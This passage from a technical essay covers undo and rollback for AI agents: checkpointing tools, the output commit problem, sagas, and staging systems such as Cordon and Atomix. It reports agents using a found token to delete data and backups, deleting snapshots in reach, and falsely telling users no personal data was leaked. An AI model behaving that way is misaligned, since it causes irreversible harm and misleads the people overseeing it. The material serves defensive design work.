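Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each of the user's prompts. According to Anthropic's documentation, it tracks only changes made with the agent's file-editing tools. The rewind command can therefore reverse a correction that the agent makes to the itinerary with the editing tool, but it can't reverse the same correction made with a shell command or restore the itinerary if a shell command deletes it. Rewind also doesn't reverse most edits by subagents (helper agents that the main one starts) or any changes to files that are symbolic or hard links. Anthropic advises users to keep using Git for permanent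 history. *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, Anthropic's documentation for its kit for building other agents, lists three tools whose changes the kit tracks, and the shell isn't one of them.

Other companies' tools have the same limit. Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, doesn't track changes made by shell commands or by tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking agents to other software. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* warns that restoring a checkpoint in the VS Code editor doesn't reverse completed terminal commands.

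The runtime can copy a file before an editing tool changes it, because the tool names the file. But a shell command can start any program, so the runtime can't tell from the command's text which files the program will write to. A layered file system avoids this problem by intercepting the writes themselves.

Some tools snapshot the whole project instead. Salesforce's Agentforce makes a checkpoint after every tool use, including commands, in a Git repository separate from the user's own. Google's Gemini CLI also uses a separate repository, but according to Google's *Checkpointing*, it takes a snapshot when the user approves a tool that modifies files, and the feature is off by default. Restoring one of these snapshots returns every project file to its earlier state, whatever changed it. But if the agent's first action is a destructive shell command, there may be no earlier snapshot to restore.

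According to Gormes' *Checkpoints and /rollback*, the open-source Hermes Agent takes a snapshot before it edits files and before it runs any command on a list of destructive ones, such as those that delete, move or overwrite files. A Python script that deletes files wouldn't match anything on the list, so running it wouldn't trigger a snapshot.

GitHub (2026) has tried both approaches. In June, rewinding its command-line agent, Copilot CLI, restored the entire project. According to GitHub's documentation at the time, this undid changes made by shell commands and restored file permissions, but it also discarded any edits the user had made since the snapshot. In August, GitHub replaced this with a rewind that doesn't need Git, restores only the files Copilot changed and skips any the user has edited since. It is unclear whether the new version still undoes changes made by shell commands, because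 GitHub's current page describes the new behaviour but also includes the old warning about the whole project.

Copilot CLI also skips files over 10 MB and records nothing for a turn in which more than 500 files change, so undo can be unavailable after a mass deletion, when a user would want it. At the 470 files a second that a developer reported for Claude Code, an agent would pass the 500-file limit in just over a second.

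In April 2026, OpenAI removed snapshots from its coding agent Codex and made the undo command report that the feature was unavailable, according to the change log reproduced in *Commit Graph*. In a later forum thread, */undo and Conversation Pollution in Codex*, a user asking for the feature's return wrote that the answer so far had been to commit work with Git or to ask Codex to reverse its own changes. Asking the agent is risky because the model has to work out what it changed, and nothing guarantees that the result matches the earlier state.

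All these tools also have to deal with the mismatch that DeltaBox avoids, here between the files and the conversation, which serves as the agent's memory. Claude Code lets the user restore the files, the conversation or both. If the user restores only the files, the conversation still describes edits that no longer exist, and the model may build on them. If the user restores only the conversation, the files contain changes that the model has no record of making. Restoring both keeps them consistent but also removes the evidence of what went wrong, so the agent may make the same mistake again unless the user changes the prompt.

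### Keeping snapshots out of the agent's reach

A snapshot has to last until someone notices the mistake. By default, Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. That is long enough for a programmer who tests the code the same afternoon, but a client who books in May for August may not check the dates until July, when snapshots kept for 30 days would be gone.

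The snapshot also has to be out of the agent's reach, unlike PocketOS's backups. Coding agents on personal computers often store snapshots where the agent can delete them. Gemini CLI and Hermes Agent both keep theirs in the user's home directory, which protects them from a command that wipes the project folder. But unless something confines it, an agent running with the user's permissions can also wipe the home directory, which would delete the project and its snapshots together.

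DeltaBox stores its frozen layers and memory images on the disk of the virtual machine in which the agent runs. That location suits the fast searching Dong and colleagues designed it for, but an agent that gained administrator rights inside the machine could probably delete the layers and images. Software outside the virtual machine can save the whole machine to storage that isn't connected to anything inside it, so that no command the agent runs inside the machine can change or delete the copy.

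Even this fails if the agent finds a password for the service that manages the machines, as the agent at PocketOS found a token for Railway. The safest arrangement is to let the agent's account create snapshots but not delete them, and to allow deletion only from an account whose password is stored nowhere the agent can read.

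## Why effects outside the system cannot be rolled back

A snapshot that the agent can't reach will restore the itinerary file and the database row, but it won't return the $400 or remove the email from the client's inbox. The bank and the client keep those records themselves, so the travel company has no snapshot of them to restore. Engineers ran into this limit long before AI agents existed, while working out how a group of computers should recover when one of them crashes.

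### The output commit problem

Suppose a program sends a message to another program in the same system, then crashes and returns to a point before it sent the message. The receiver now holds a message that, according to the sender's records, nobody sent. The system can fix this by rolling back the receiver too. That may force a third program back, and in bad cases every program returns to its starting state, which researchers call the domino effect. These rollbacks waste work, but they restore consistency because every program involved can go back.

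A system can't roll back a receiver outside it. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) gives the examples of a printer, which can't unprint a character, and a cash machine, which can't retrieve money it has given to a customer. The sender must therefore never return to a state from before it sent the message. Before releasing any output, the system has to make sure that it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later. This is the output commit problem, which Elnozahy and colleagues credit to a 1985 paper by Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini.

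Strom and Yemini's patent on their method, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, gives the example of a printer. Program B is about to print a page that depends on the third message B received, which in turn depends on the sixth message program A received. B has saved all three of its messages to disk, but A has saved only its first five. If B printed the page and A then crashed, A would restart without the sixth message, and the page would report the result of something that, according to the system's records, never happened.

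The system therefore holds the page until the programs have saved every message it depends on. To check this, it compares two lists with one number per program. The first list gives the latest message the page depends on, here (6, 3), and the second gives the latest message saved, here (5, 3). The page must wait until the first program has saved message 6. The system should also save input from outside, such as the hotel's confirmation number, before acting on it, because the hotel might not send it again.

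This solves the problem for crashes. After a restart, the system replays the saved messages and returns to the state that printed the page, and nobody has a reason to go back further. An agent's mistakes are harder to handle. The travel company could save every message its agent receives, recover the agent's exact state after any crash, and still want to roll back past the charge when someone notices the wrong week. To release the charge with the same confidence, the company would have to know that nobody will ever find a mistake in the work that led to it. Checking the work first makes such a discovery less likely, but no log can rule it out.

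The 1985 method also assumes that a program given the same messages will do the same thing again, which language models don't reliably do. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces the trouble with agents' rewind features to the output commit problem. Rewinding resets the agent but doesn't undo what it did to other companies' services. The paper notes that Google's documentation for its agent development kit warns users about this.

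Better record-keeping doesn't remove the limit. A runtime can save its record of an action just before or just after performing it. If a failure occurs between the two steps, saving first can leave a record of a payment that was never made, and saving afterward can leave a payment with no record. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) tested both orders with a failure at that point, and recovery failed about equally often in each. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recent recovery systems for agents, including Cordon, and finds that all still depend on how the outside service treats an effect after its release.

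### Gray's classes of action

Jim Gray, a database researcher then at the computer maker Tandem, had already built the limit into the theory of transactions. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, divided actions into three classes:

| Class | Definition | Gray's examples | In the trip booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | The system need not undo it | Writing to a temporary file | Rough notes the agent makes while comparing hotels |
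| Protected | The system can and must undo it if the transaction fails | Updating a database | The database row, and the itinerary file if the runtime takes snapshots |
| Real | Nobody can undo it once it has happened | Dispensing cash, moving an aircraft's wing | The email |

Gray's rule was to put off real actions until the transaction commits, so that a failed transaction never performs them. Committing is also a real action, because the change to the database row can be rolled back only until the commit. After that, the company can change the row only with another transaction.

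Gray compares a database's log to the string that Theseus unwound on the way into the Labyrinth. A log lets a database return to an earlier state, but it can't reverse effects outside the database, just as following the string back to the entrance didn't revive the Minotaur.

The $400 charge doesn't fit neatly into any of the three classes. Gray discusses almost the same case, a travel agent who books flights, cars and hotels for a customer who may later cancel. The hotel treats its booking as a separate transaction, and once it is finished, the travel agent can't abort it alone. The travel agent has to ask for a cancellation, which is a new transaction. Gray therefore adds a class for dealings with other organisations, where only compensation is possible.

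### What stands in the way

Dispensing cash and sending an email are both real actions, but they are hard to reverse for different reasons, and the reason affects what the company can still do.

Once the client has read the email, deleting it doesn't make the client forget what it contained. A leaked password is a partial exception. If the agent pastes the password for the travel database into the email, the company can change the password so that the leaked one stops working. Someone may have already used it to copy the database, but it can't be used to get in again. The company has this remedy because it controls access to the database. It would have no similar remedy if the agent had mentioned another client's illness instead.

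A correction can change what the client believes but not what the client has already done. Suppose the client reads that the trip starts on 14 June, buys a non-refundable flight and arranges a week off work. A correction an hour later leaves the client with a useless ticket. Had it arrived before the client bought the flight, the mistake would have done almost no harm. The company can't tell from its own systems whether the client bought the flight before the correction arrived.

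Some reversals need another party's consent. Suppose a travel company's agent cancels a hotel booking that the client wanted. The company still has all the details and can ask for the room again within a minute, but the hotel may already have sold it. Both the hotel and the new guest would then have to agree to give it back. Restoring the company's database from a snapshot would not recover the room, however recent the snapshot.

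Written rules can also make an effect final after a certain time. The deadline for reversing a payment depends on the payment system used. Visa and Mastercard set the rules for their cards. Nacha sets them for ACH, the network that carries most ordinary transfers between US banks, and the Federal Reserve sets them for FedNow, its instant payment service.

| How the company paid the $400 | What the rules allow afterwards |
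|---|---|
| Card | The cardholder's bank can dispute the charge, usually within 120 days, on grounds such as fraud or a service the customer never received |
| ACH transfer | The sender's side can reverse it within five banking days for certain errors, such as a wrong amount or a wrong recipient |
| FedNow transfer | The payment is final once it settles, and the sender can only ask for the money back |

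None of these rules helps much when the agent has booked the wrong week. The amount is right, the money went to the intended hotel, and the hotel is ready to provide the room the agent booked. The rules mostly correct payment errors, and the agent's mistake was in choosing what to buy. Even though the company paid by the most reversible of the three methods, it will probably get its money back only if the hotel's cancellation terms allow a refund or the hotel chooses to give one anyway.

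Deletion can be irreversible even when nothing leaves the company. If an agent erases the only copy of a client's signed form, the company cannot restore it, even though nobody outside has learned anything or needs to agree to a reversal. Keeping more copies does not always prevent this. If ten encrypted backups all depend on one key, an agent that deletes the only copy of the key makes all ten unreadable.

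### Whose system, whose copy

Deleted data may be recoverable if someone else still holds a copy. Only Railway, for example, could reverse the PocketOS deletion. A customer that doesn't know what copies its provider keeps has to plan as if a deletion were final.

Some effects outside the system can also be undone if the receiver cooperates. *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system* makes an exception to its rule about withholding output when the receiver is a database that can take part in recovery. The system can send such a database a request early. The database does the work but waits for a final signal before committing it, and discards the work if the signal is to abort. A printer can't do this, but a hotel could hold a room for a day without charging for it. During that day, the booking would be almost as easy to undo as the company's own database row.

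A rollback can also miss data on the server that runs the model, which users may not expect. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that rewinding a conversation may not completely remove its latest turns, because the server can keep cached calculations from them. In an audit the paper cites, these leftovers changed a decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the removed text was no longer in the request. A company that rents its model from a provider may have no way to clear that cache.

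### Requests that only read

Even a read-only lookup sends information outside the system, where rollback cannot reach it. Suppose the client is planning an unannounced takeover, and the agent searches a hotel website for rooms near the target company's head office on three dates in June. The website's log now contains the place and the dates. If the runtime then rolls the agent back, it deletes the agent's record of the search but cannot delete the website's.

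Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026), in *MosaicLeaks*, measured how much an observer could learn from an agent's web searches alone. They wrote 1,001 research tasks, most of which required the agent to combine a company's private documents with public web pages. A second model saw only the searches, in order, and tried to work out what the private documents contained. In one example, the agent searches twice for the 2020 traffic growth of a shop called Lee's Market, then searches for something else using the figure 15 percent. The observer can infer that the shop's online traffic grew by 15 percent, although no single search reveals it.

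With one small model, Qwen3-4B, the observer recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0 percent of runs. Telling models to protect privacy had inconsistent effects, and training them only to answer correctly made the leaks worse. When Gurung and colleagues added a penalty for leaks to the training, Qwen3-4B's leak rate fell to 6.5 percent and its accuracy rose from 48.7 to 58.1 percent. The observer in these tests saw every search, as a search provider might. An observer that saw only some searches would probably learn less.

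An agent can also reveal information without typing it, because a website can record what the agent clicks as well as what it enters. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gave shopping agents a mixture of relevant and irrelevant personal facts and ran them 1,080 times on Amazon and eBay. The agents revealed irrelevant facts about five times as often through clicks, scrolling and other navigation as through the text they entered. For example, an agent buying glucose test strips for someone recently divorced might search only for "glucose test strips" but click on a filter for divorce party supplies.

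*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had instructions not to disclose personal details. In one task, an agent learns from a membership list that its user belongs to a trade union, then registers the user for a community event on another website. The site lets people register through the union or without naming any organisation, and either option completes the task. Across 9,760 sessions with six models, agents that knew a secret chose the option that revealed it 61.1 percent of the time. The rate in normal use is probably lower, because the test pages always offered a revealing option and ordinary websites don't.

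In 34.5 percent of the sessions with a leak, the agent told the user in its final answer that it had disclosed no personal information. A user who believes this won't look for a remedy, and a runtime that lets every read-only tool run freely won't trigger one. The most reliable protection is to keep the information from the agent. When Roh and colleagues removed the irrelevant facts before the agent started, its success at the shopping task also rose by up to 17.9 percent.

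### An email store with an undo command

The output commit rule forbids a system from rolling back past anything the outside world has seen. The tool in Brown and Patterson's *Undo for Operators* (2003) lets the administrator of an email server roll back anyway, then gives users an explanation of what has changed. It was meant for mistakes such as a badly configured spam filter, which can discard people's mail for days before anyone notices.

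The method has three steps, called rewind, repair and replay. Rewind restores the whole server, including its operating system, to a point before the mistake. Repair lets the administrator fix the filter or anything else. Replay then repeats everything that users and outside senders have asked the server to do since that point. It can do this because a separate program in front of the server records each request before the server handles it. The record describes what someone wanted, such as the deletion of a particular message, rather than what the faulty server did. Replay therefore delivers mail that the old filter threw away.

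The same idea would help the travel company recover the 300 orders it would lose by restoring its database to 9:59. If the company had recorded the incoming requests, it could restore the database and replay every request except the agent's booking. The client's budget would return to $2,000, and the replayed $250 train ticket would bring it to the correct $1,750 without anyone having to work it out. The company would still have to stop the replay from charging 300 cards again.

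Replay can produce a mailbox that contradicts what its owner remembers. For example, the repaired filter may remove a message on Tuesday that the owner read on Monday. The tool keeps a short fingerprint of what each user saw and compares it with the result of the replay. If a message has changed or disappeared, the tool puts a note in the user's mailbox with an apology and an explanation. It ignores new messages and changes in order, which users rarely notice. If a user deleted a message after reading text that has since changed, the tool cancels the deletion and lets the user decide again, because the old text may have been the reason for deleting it.

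After the server is repaired, Brown and Patterson's tool could use replay to deliver a message that the server had rejected because of the fault. They decided against this because the sender, having been notified of the rejection, may already have phoned the recipient or sent the message another way. Instead, the server waits before making a rejection final, typically for four hours, to give the administrator time to find the mistake. Meanwhile, it notifies the sender that the first attempt failed and that it will keep trying.

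The tool added between 62 and 484 milliseconds to typical email sessions, and a 120 GB disk could hold about three weeks of requests from 10,000 users. For that many users, rewinding half an hour of peak traffic took nearly ten minutes, and replaying it would take about 23 minutes at the measured speed. During that time new mail had to wait, and users could read their mailboxes but not change them. The rewind could take as little as eight seconds if the administrator gave up the ability to reverse the undo.

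Brown and Patterson expected users to accept changes to their mail if the explanations were good enough, since people already accepted notes from virus filters in place of infected messages, but they didn't test this in 2003. Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) later found in a study with human participants that the tool made the email service more dependable, though parts of its behaviour needed improvement. An explanation probably satisfies someone whose inbox has changed more easily than someone who has bought a flight for the wrong week.

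The tool also works only on the server's own mail. In the performance tests, every message stayed in a single email store, and Brown and Patterson wrote that they had no plans to attempt "unsending" email on the Internet. They mentioned a 1997 proposal by Rubin, Boneh and Fu for doing so, but it covered only messages the recipient hadn't yet read.

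## Holding outgoing effects back until the work has been checked

Staging means that the runtime holds back an effect it can't undo, such as an email to a client, until the effect passes a check.

### The trip booking with an outbox

Suppose the client asked for a hotel from 21 June and the agent is mistakenly booking it from 14 June. With staging, the agent writes the itinerary to a private copy of the files and changes the database row in a private version of the data. It can read its changes, but everyone else still sees the old file and row. When the agent calls the payment tool, the runtime adds the charge to an outbox, a list of effects waiting for release, instead of contacting the hotel. It then notifies the agent that the charge is queued. The email goes into the same outbox.

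When the agent has finished, a fixed rule, a second model or a person checks all four pieces of work against the client's request.

| Action | Where it waits | If the check passes | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itinerary file | Private copy | The runtime copies it to the real folder | The runtime deletes the copy |
| Database row | Private version | The runtime commits the change | The runtime discards the change |
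| $400 charge | Outbox | The runtime sends the payment request | The runtime removes the entry |
| Email | Outbox | The runtime sends it | The runtime removes the entry |

Checking each tool call as it happened would probably have missed the mistake, because 14 June is a valid date for a hotel booking. Sometimes each action is harmless and only the combination is wrong. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) give the example of an agent with a budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both calls succeed, which puts the agent €100 over budget. It then notices and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. If the runtime had held both bookings, the check could have added up the prices before anyone paid.

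Staging doesn't hold back searches, because the agent needs their results to continue, so they can still give away the client's plans.

### Delayed output in operating systems

Operating systems researchers used the same idea to make saving files both safe and fast. When a program saves a file, the computer can make the program wait until the data is on the disk, which is safe but slow. It can also let the program continue at once, but then the user may see "saved" just before a power cut destroys the data.

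*Rethink the Sync* (Nightingale, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2006) describes xsyncfs, a file system that lets a program continue without waiting for its data to reach the disk. The system holds back anything the program shows on the screen or sends over the network until the data behind that output is on the disk. The user therefore never sees "saved" before it is true.

To know which output to hold, the operating system marks every program that has made an unsaved change. If a marked program passes data to another program, the second one is marked too. Where the system can't follow the data, it pauses the program until the changes have been saved to disk. In tests that used the disk heavily, xsyncfs came within 7 percent of the speed of the fast, unsafe method. It was up to a hundred times faster than a file system that both made programs wait and protected against power cuts.

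An agent runtime can adopt both techniques, holding output back and tracking what depends on what. It will usually have to hold output longer, because checking a booking takes more time than writing to a disk.

### Cordon's condition for release

Cordon, the system that left fewer traces than Git when it rolled back an agent's file changes, also stages external effects. Chen and colleagues treat the agent's whole task as one transaction, *T*, and allow it to commit only under this condition:

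commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*ₜ) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

Here *E* stands for the task's external effects, *W* for its local writes and *D* for its local deletions. The task must satisfy the constraints *C*ₜ, which are the user's intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy at time *t*. Every external effect must also still be in the outbox, and the runtime must still be able to undo every local write and deletion.

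An approval can go out of date. If a manager approves the charge at ten o'clock and the client cancels the trip at five past, the runtime should no longer send the charge. Cordon therefore ties each approval to one period of time, as well as to one action and one destination.

An approved action can also have the wrong result. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of a request to change invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". Even if the agent's request is well formed, the tool passes it on and the database reports success, the stored result can differ from what the task called for. The paper proposes comparing the actual change with the declared one before the change commits.

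Chen and colleagues also argue for checking the whole task. Every safeguard observes only part of what an agent does. If a harmful task and a harmless one look identical in that part, the safeguard has to treat them alike and will be wrong about one of them. For example, a filter that checks only outgoing email can't catch a wrong date in "Your hotel is booked from 14 June", because the message is the same whether the client asked for the 14th or the 21st. A more sophisticated filter would also miss the error unless it had access to the client's request.

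### Which results fed which effects

Cordon records how each result contributed to later ones, and Chen and colleagues call this record lineage. In their main example, an agent investigates a service failure. It reads a log that happens to contain an API key, summarises the log, and drafts a message to the staff on call in Slack, a workplace chat service. Each step is routine, but together they may carry the key into a chat channel.

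Cordon labels every result a tool returns and adds a link whenever a later step uses that result. Here the links run from the log to the summary and from the summary to the message. Before releasing the message, Cordon follows these links back and checks whether the message's channel may receive material derived from the key. A filter that searches the message for the key itself would miss a reworded or encoded version.

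Such a record is hardest to keep for text the model composes itself, because the wording may not show which earlier result it came from. If a cautious runtime assumed that each message depends on everything the model has read so far, one secret in the first file would hold up every message for the rest of the task.

Each entry in Cordon's outbox contains the destination, pointers to the content and its lineage, the state of any approval, and a status such as pending, released or aborted. It also has an idempotency key, an identifier sent with a request so that the receiver carries out the request only once, even if it is sent again.

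A shell command could bypass the outbox by sending the email itself. To prevent this, Cordon runs each command in a temporary copy of the working folder, lets it write only there, and blocks the network by default. If a tool declares that it needs the network, Cordon routes its traffic through a proxy that allows only listed hosts. If a tool can't describe its effects, Cordon either rejects the call or records that the call crossed the boundary.

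None of this is enough to determine which week is right. Most of the rules Chen and colleagues list concern secrets, permissions, untrusted input and records. The travel company would have to add its own rule that the dates in the charge must match the dates in the request. That is easy if the client filled in a form, but if the client wrote "the week after the conference", a person or program has to work out which week that is.

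### Recovery after a crash

Just before it commits, Cordon writes a manifest listing the staged file changes, the deletions and the effects waiting in the outbox. After a crash, its recovery steps depend on how far the task had got.

| When the crash happened | What Cordon does on restart |
|---|---|
| Before any command had left a record of running | Aborts the task |
| While commands were running | Leaves the task for a person to review, because it can't prove how far they got |
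| During the check | Runs the check again |
| After it wrote the manifest but before it finished committing | Completes the file changes if they still match the manifest, and otherwise rolls them back |
| After it sent an effect | Doesn't send it again without evidence that the first attempt failed |

In the last case, the hotel may or may not have received the payment request. Cordon records the available information and marks the charge for an audit or a compensating action.

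### The test on 45 risky tasks

Chen and colleagues wrote 45 tasks in which an agent would do something harmful, and ran them with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The tasks covered five kinds of risk, including changes to sensitive files, leaks of secrets and mass deletions.

With no protection, the agent completed the harmful action in all 45 cases. Chen and colleagues also built adapters that imitated existing defences, such as prompt filters, checks on individual tools, sandboxes and output filters. Cordon stopped all 45, while the adapters stopped 14 before commit, detected 5 only afterwards, and missed 26.

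In one task, the agent ran what looked like a routine helper command, which also added data to the settings for SSH, the program used for remote logins. The adapter missed this write, but Cordon detected it because the command had made it in the temporary copy. In another task, a cleanup command deleted a large number of files inside a folder where the agent was allowed to work. A sandbox would allow that, but Cordon had a limit on how many files one task could delete.

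The result is better evidence about Cordon's design than about how often Cordon would help in practice. Chen and colleagues chose risks that become visible across several steps, the kind Cordon is designed to catch, and the adapters were their own imitations of other defences. Since all 45 tasks were harmful, a system that blocked everything would also have scored 45. They also tested Cordon on harmless tasks from two standard benchmarks. On one, the agent's success rate was 90.0 percent with Cordon and 87.5 percent without it, and on the other it was 100 percent both ways. So Cordon wasn't blocking everything, though the scores don't show how often it asked for approval it didn't need.

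These were the costs on the 45 risky tasks, with waiting for approval included:

| Setting | Mean time per task | Approval events | Tokens in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Cordon | 25.55 s | 0 | 1.89 million |
| Cordon, approving every request | 31.35 s | 45 | 1.36 million |
| Cordon, rejecting risky requests | 23.64 s | 36 | 1.42 million |
| Cordon, a mixture | 31.12 s | 40 | 1.45 million |

Approving everything made tasks 23 percent slower. Excluding the wait for approval, tasks took about a quarter less time with Cordon than without it, so each approval must have taken roughly 12 seconds. Approval will take longer when the employee is in a meeting.

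Chen and colleagues attribute the savings to stopping unsafe tasks before the agent did more work on them. That can't be the whole explanation, because token use was lowest in the runs where every request was approved. A company whose tasks are mostly harmless shouldn't expect to save a quarter of its tokens this way.

### Several attempts at one booking

Staging is harder when several agents work on one job and the company will keep only the best attempt. In another of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, one agent reserves a meeting room, and a second agent sees the reservation and sends out invitations naming the room. The second agent's attempt is chosen, so the system cancels everything the first agent did, including the reservation, and the guests have invitations to a room that nobody has booked.

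Trofimov and Novikov compare Cordon with Atomix, a runtime from February 2026 that also stages effects but tracks such dependencies between attempts. Atomix gives every tool call a number, called an epoch, and a transaction takes the highest number among its calls. It also keeps a progress marker, called a frontier, for each resource, such as a database row or a mailbox. If a resource's marker is at 3, every transaction numbered below 3 that touches that resource has committed or aborted.

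Once an agent has made its last call, Atomix seals the transaction so that the list of resources it touches can't grow. If the transaction has number *e*, it may commit only when

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e* for every resource *r* that it read or wants to change.

Suppose three copies of the travel agent look for the client's hotel in different ways, and a controller will choose the best result. All three read the client's budget and write an email to the client. Their transactions are numbered 1, 2 and 3.

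| Event | Budget marker | Mailbox marker | Emails held |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three attempts finish | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| The controller chooses attempt 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Attempt 1 aborts | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Attempt 2 aborts | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Attempt 3 commits | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Attempt 3 can't send its email as soon as the controller chooses it, because the other two attempts might still have changes to withdraw. The markers move only when both have finished aborting. Atomix then checks whether anything attempt 3 read has changed since. If another agent has charged a train ticket to the same budget, attempt 3 aborts and runs again with the new figure. Otherwise the email goes out, and the client gets one email instead of three.

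If an effect has a known reversal, as a booking with free cancellation does, Atomix can release it immediately and reverse it if the attempt loses.

With separate markers, unrelated tasks don't wait for each other. When 64 agents worked on separate orders, a single shared marker made each task wait 2.4 seconds on average, while separate markers added no wait. But the scheme relies on the software that runs the agents to move the markers correctly. When the developers deliberately moved them too early, all 200 trials committed in the wrong order, and nothing committed when they never moved them.

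### Atomix under faults

Atomix's developers made tool calls fail at random and counted how often the agent still finished its task cleanly. Some calls failed after the tool had already done its work, as happens when a reply gets lost. At a failure rate of 10 percent per call, an agent that makes ten calls has only a 35 percent chance of finishing without a fault.

They compared Atomix with restoring a snapshot and replaying the work, and with no transactions at all. These were the success rates when 10 percent of calls failed:

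| Benchmark | Atomix | Snapshot and replay | No transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (customer service for a shop) | 73% | 63% | 27% |
| WebArena (websites) | 73% | 68% | 13% |
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 63% | 62% | 3% |

Snapshots completed tasks about as often as Atomix. Atomix's ten-point lead on τ-bench came from only 30 runs. In a larger set of 114 runs, Atomix succeeded in 59 percent and snapshots in 54 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

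In another test, each method was given 500 emails that it should not send, because a tool had failed or timed out, another attempt had won, the data had changed or a check had failed. Atomix sent none of them, and snapshot and replay sent 200. Compensating actions sent 400, because they begin only after the email has gone. The agent without transactions sent all 500. Every method also delivered all 500 of the emails that it should have sent, so Atomix's result did not come from blocking all email.

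A system that sends nothing before commit should score zero. Two older methods also scored zero once developers had written code specifically for the email tool. These methods needed about 30 to 50 lines per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. Atomix's score also depends on someone telling it that an email can't be undone. When the email tool was wrongly labelled, 300 of the 500 emails went out.

Atomix also doesn't check whether an email is correct, so it could send emails in the right order and still give the client the wrong week. In a separate test, it committed all 22 requests that broke the rules of the task. After the developers added a check that ran just before commit, it committed none.

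### Releasing the charge and the email together

Even after the work passes its check, the runtime can't release the charge and the email as a single unit. It has to contact the hotel and the mail server one after the other, and one of them may fail. Trofimov and Novikov point out that no runtime can rule this out by itself. The services would have to guarantee the action first and then wait for a final signal to carry it out, which ordinary mail servers and most web services don't support.

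Atomix retries a failed release a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects went out and which didn't. The company can reduce the damage by choosing which effect goes out first. If it charges the card first and the payment fails, it can drop the email, whereas sending the email first may leave the client with a confirmation for a room that nobody has paid for.

### When the agent needs the real reply

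Sometimes the agent can't continue without the real response to a call that is waiting in the outbox. For example, it may need a confirmation number that a hotel issues only on payment.

The runtime can sometimes get the information without causing the effect. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of requesting a quote, which only reads a price. An agent with €1,500 to spend could ask for both prices, find that they come to €1,600 and book neither. But a quote can expire before the check is finished. If the hotel's $400 quote lasts fifteen minutes and the check takes an hour, the room may cost $460 by the time the runtime releases the charge. The company can cap the payment, so that a booking above the cap goes back to the agent. Some hotels will also hold a room at the quoted price for a while.

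If the agent only needs to copy something from the missing reply, it can use a placeholder. It writes "Your confirmation number is" followed by a blank in the email, and the runtime fills in the number once the hotel has answered. The rest of the email can be checked in advance. A placeholder doesn't work when the agent has to decide something based on the reply. For example, if the hotel answers that only a room with two single beds is left, the agent may need to look for another hotel.

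A simulated reply lets the agent practise the rest of the task. *Gecko* (2026) describes a simulator that imitates tools, tracks the state they would have changed and gives feedback on each attempt. If an attempt fails, the next one starts from the same saved state. After a successful rehearsal, the agent uses it as a guide and does the task again with the real tools, with instructions to check and replace any simulated or outdated values. For the travel company, a rehearsal could show that the agent has the wrong week, but it couldn't produce a valid confirmation number.

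Software can also guess the reply and correct itself later. Speculator, the project xsyncfs builds on, did this for files stored on other computers. It saved the program's state, let the program continue with a predicted reply, and restored the saved state if the prediction was wrong. *AOSpec* (2026) does something similar for agents. While a tool is still running, it drafts several possible replies and lets the agent continue from them. When the real reply arrives, it keeps only the continuation whose draft matches that reply exactly.

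Guessing a reply works when it has few possible values, such as "available" or "sold out". A confirmation number of six letters and digits has about 2.2 billion possible values, so a guess would almost never match. The bigger obstacle is that guessing saves time while a real reply is on its way, but a staged charge hasn't been sent, so no reply is coming. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) starts predicted actions early only if they just read data, and leaves out writes that can't be undone. Guessing can prepare the agent for the hotel's possible replies, but someone still has to decide whether to pay.

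The remaining option is to split the task at the point where the real reply arrives. The agent finds the hotel, writes the itinerary, prepares the database change and queues the charge. A check compares all of this with the client's request, and the runtime releases the charge. When the hotel sends the confirmation number, the agent finishes the email, and a second check approves it. In Cordon, the two parts would have to be separate transactions, because a transaction can't commit after one of its effects has left the outbox.

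The split should come as late as possible. If the agent compares hotels, settles the dates and drafts most of the email before it pays, the first check covers nearly the whole job, with only the number missing. It would cover almost nothing if the agent paid before settling the dates. After the split, dropping the rest of the task no longer cancels the charge, so a mistake found in the second check will cost the company whatever part of the payment the hotel keeps.

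Some jobs consist almost entirely of such points. Suppose the agent is negotiating a group discount with the hotel. It has to offer 15 percent to find out whether the hotel will accept it, and its next offer depends on the answer. Trofimov and Novikov note that full staging isn't available for a negotiation. The runtime can still hold each offer briefly to check it against the client's limits, but it has to send that offer before the agent can write the next one.

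## Compensating actions and sagas

Once the runtime has released the $400 charge, the travel company can no longer cancel it. If the booking is for the wrong week, someone has to ask the hotel for a refund, which is a compensating action. Gray compared transactions to contracts. People who regret a valid contract can't annul it, so they adjust it with further agreements or go to court.

### Sagas

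*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) applies this idea to whole jobs. Long transactions hold database resources and delay shorter ones, as an agent's ten-minute transaction would. To avoid this, the paper proposes splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones that commit separately, which it calls a saga. The database guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions make up for the completed steps.

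Write *T* for a step and *C* for its compensation. A saga of *n* steps may then end in only two ways. Either all the steps run:

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ

or a step fails after the first *j* have committed, and their compensations run in reverse:

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

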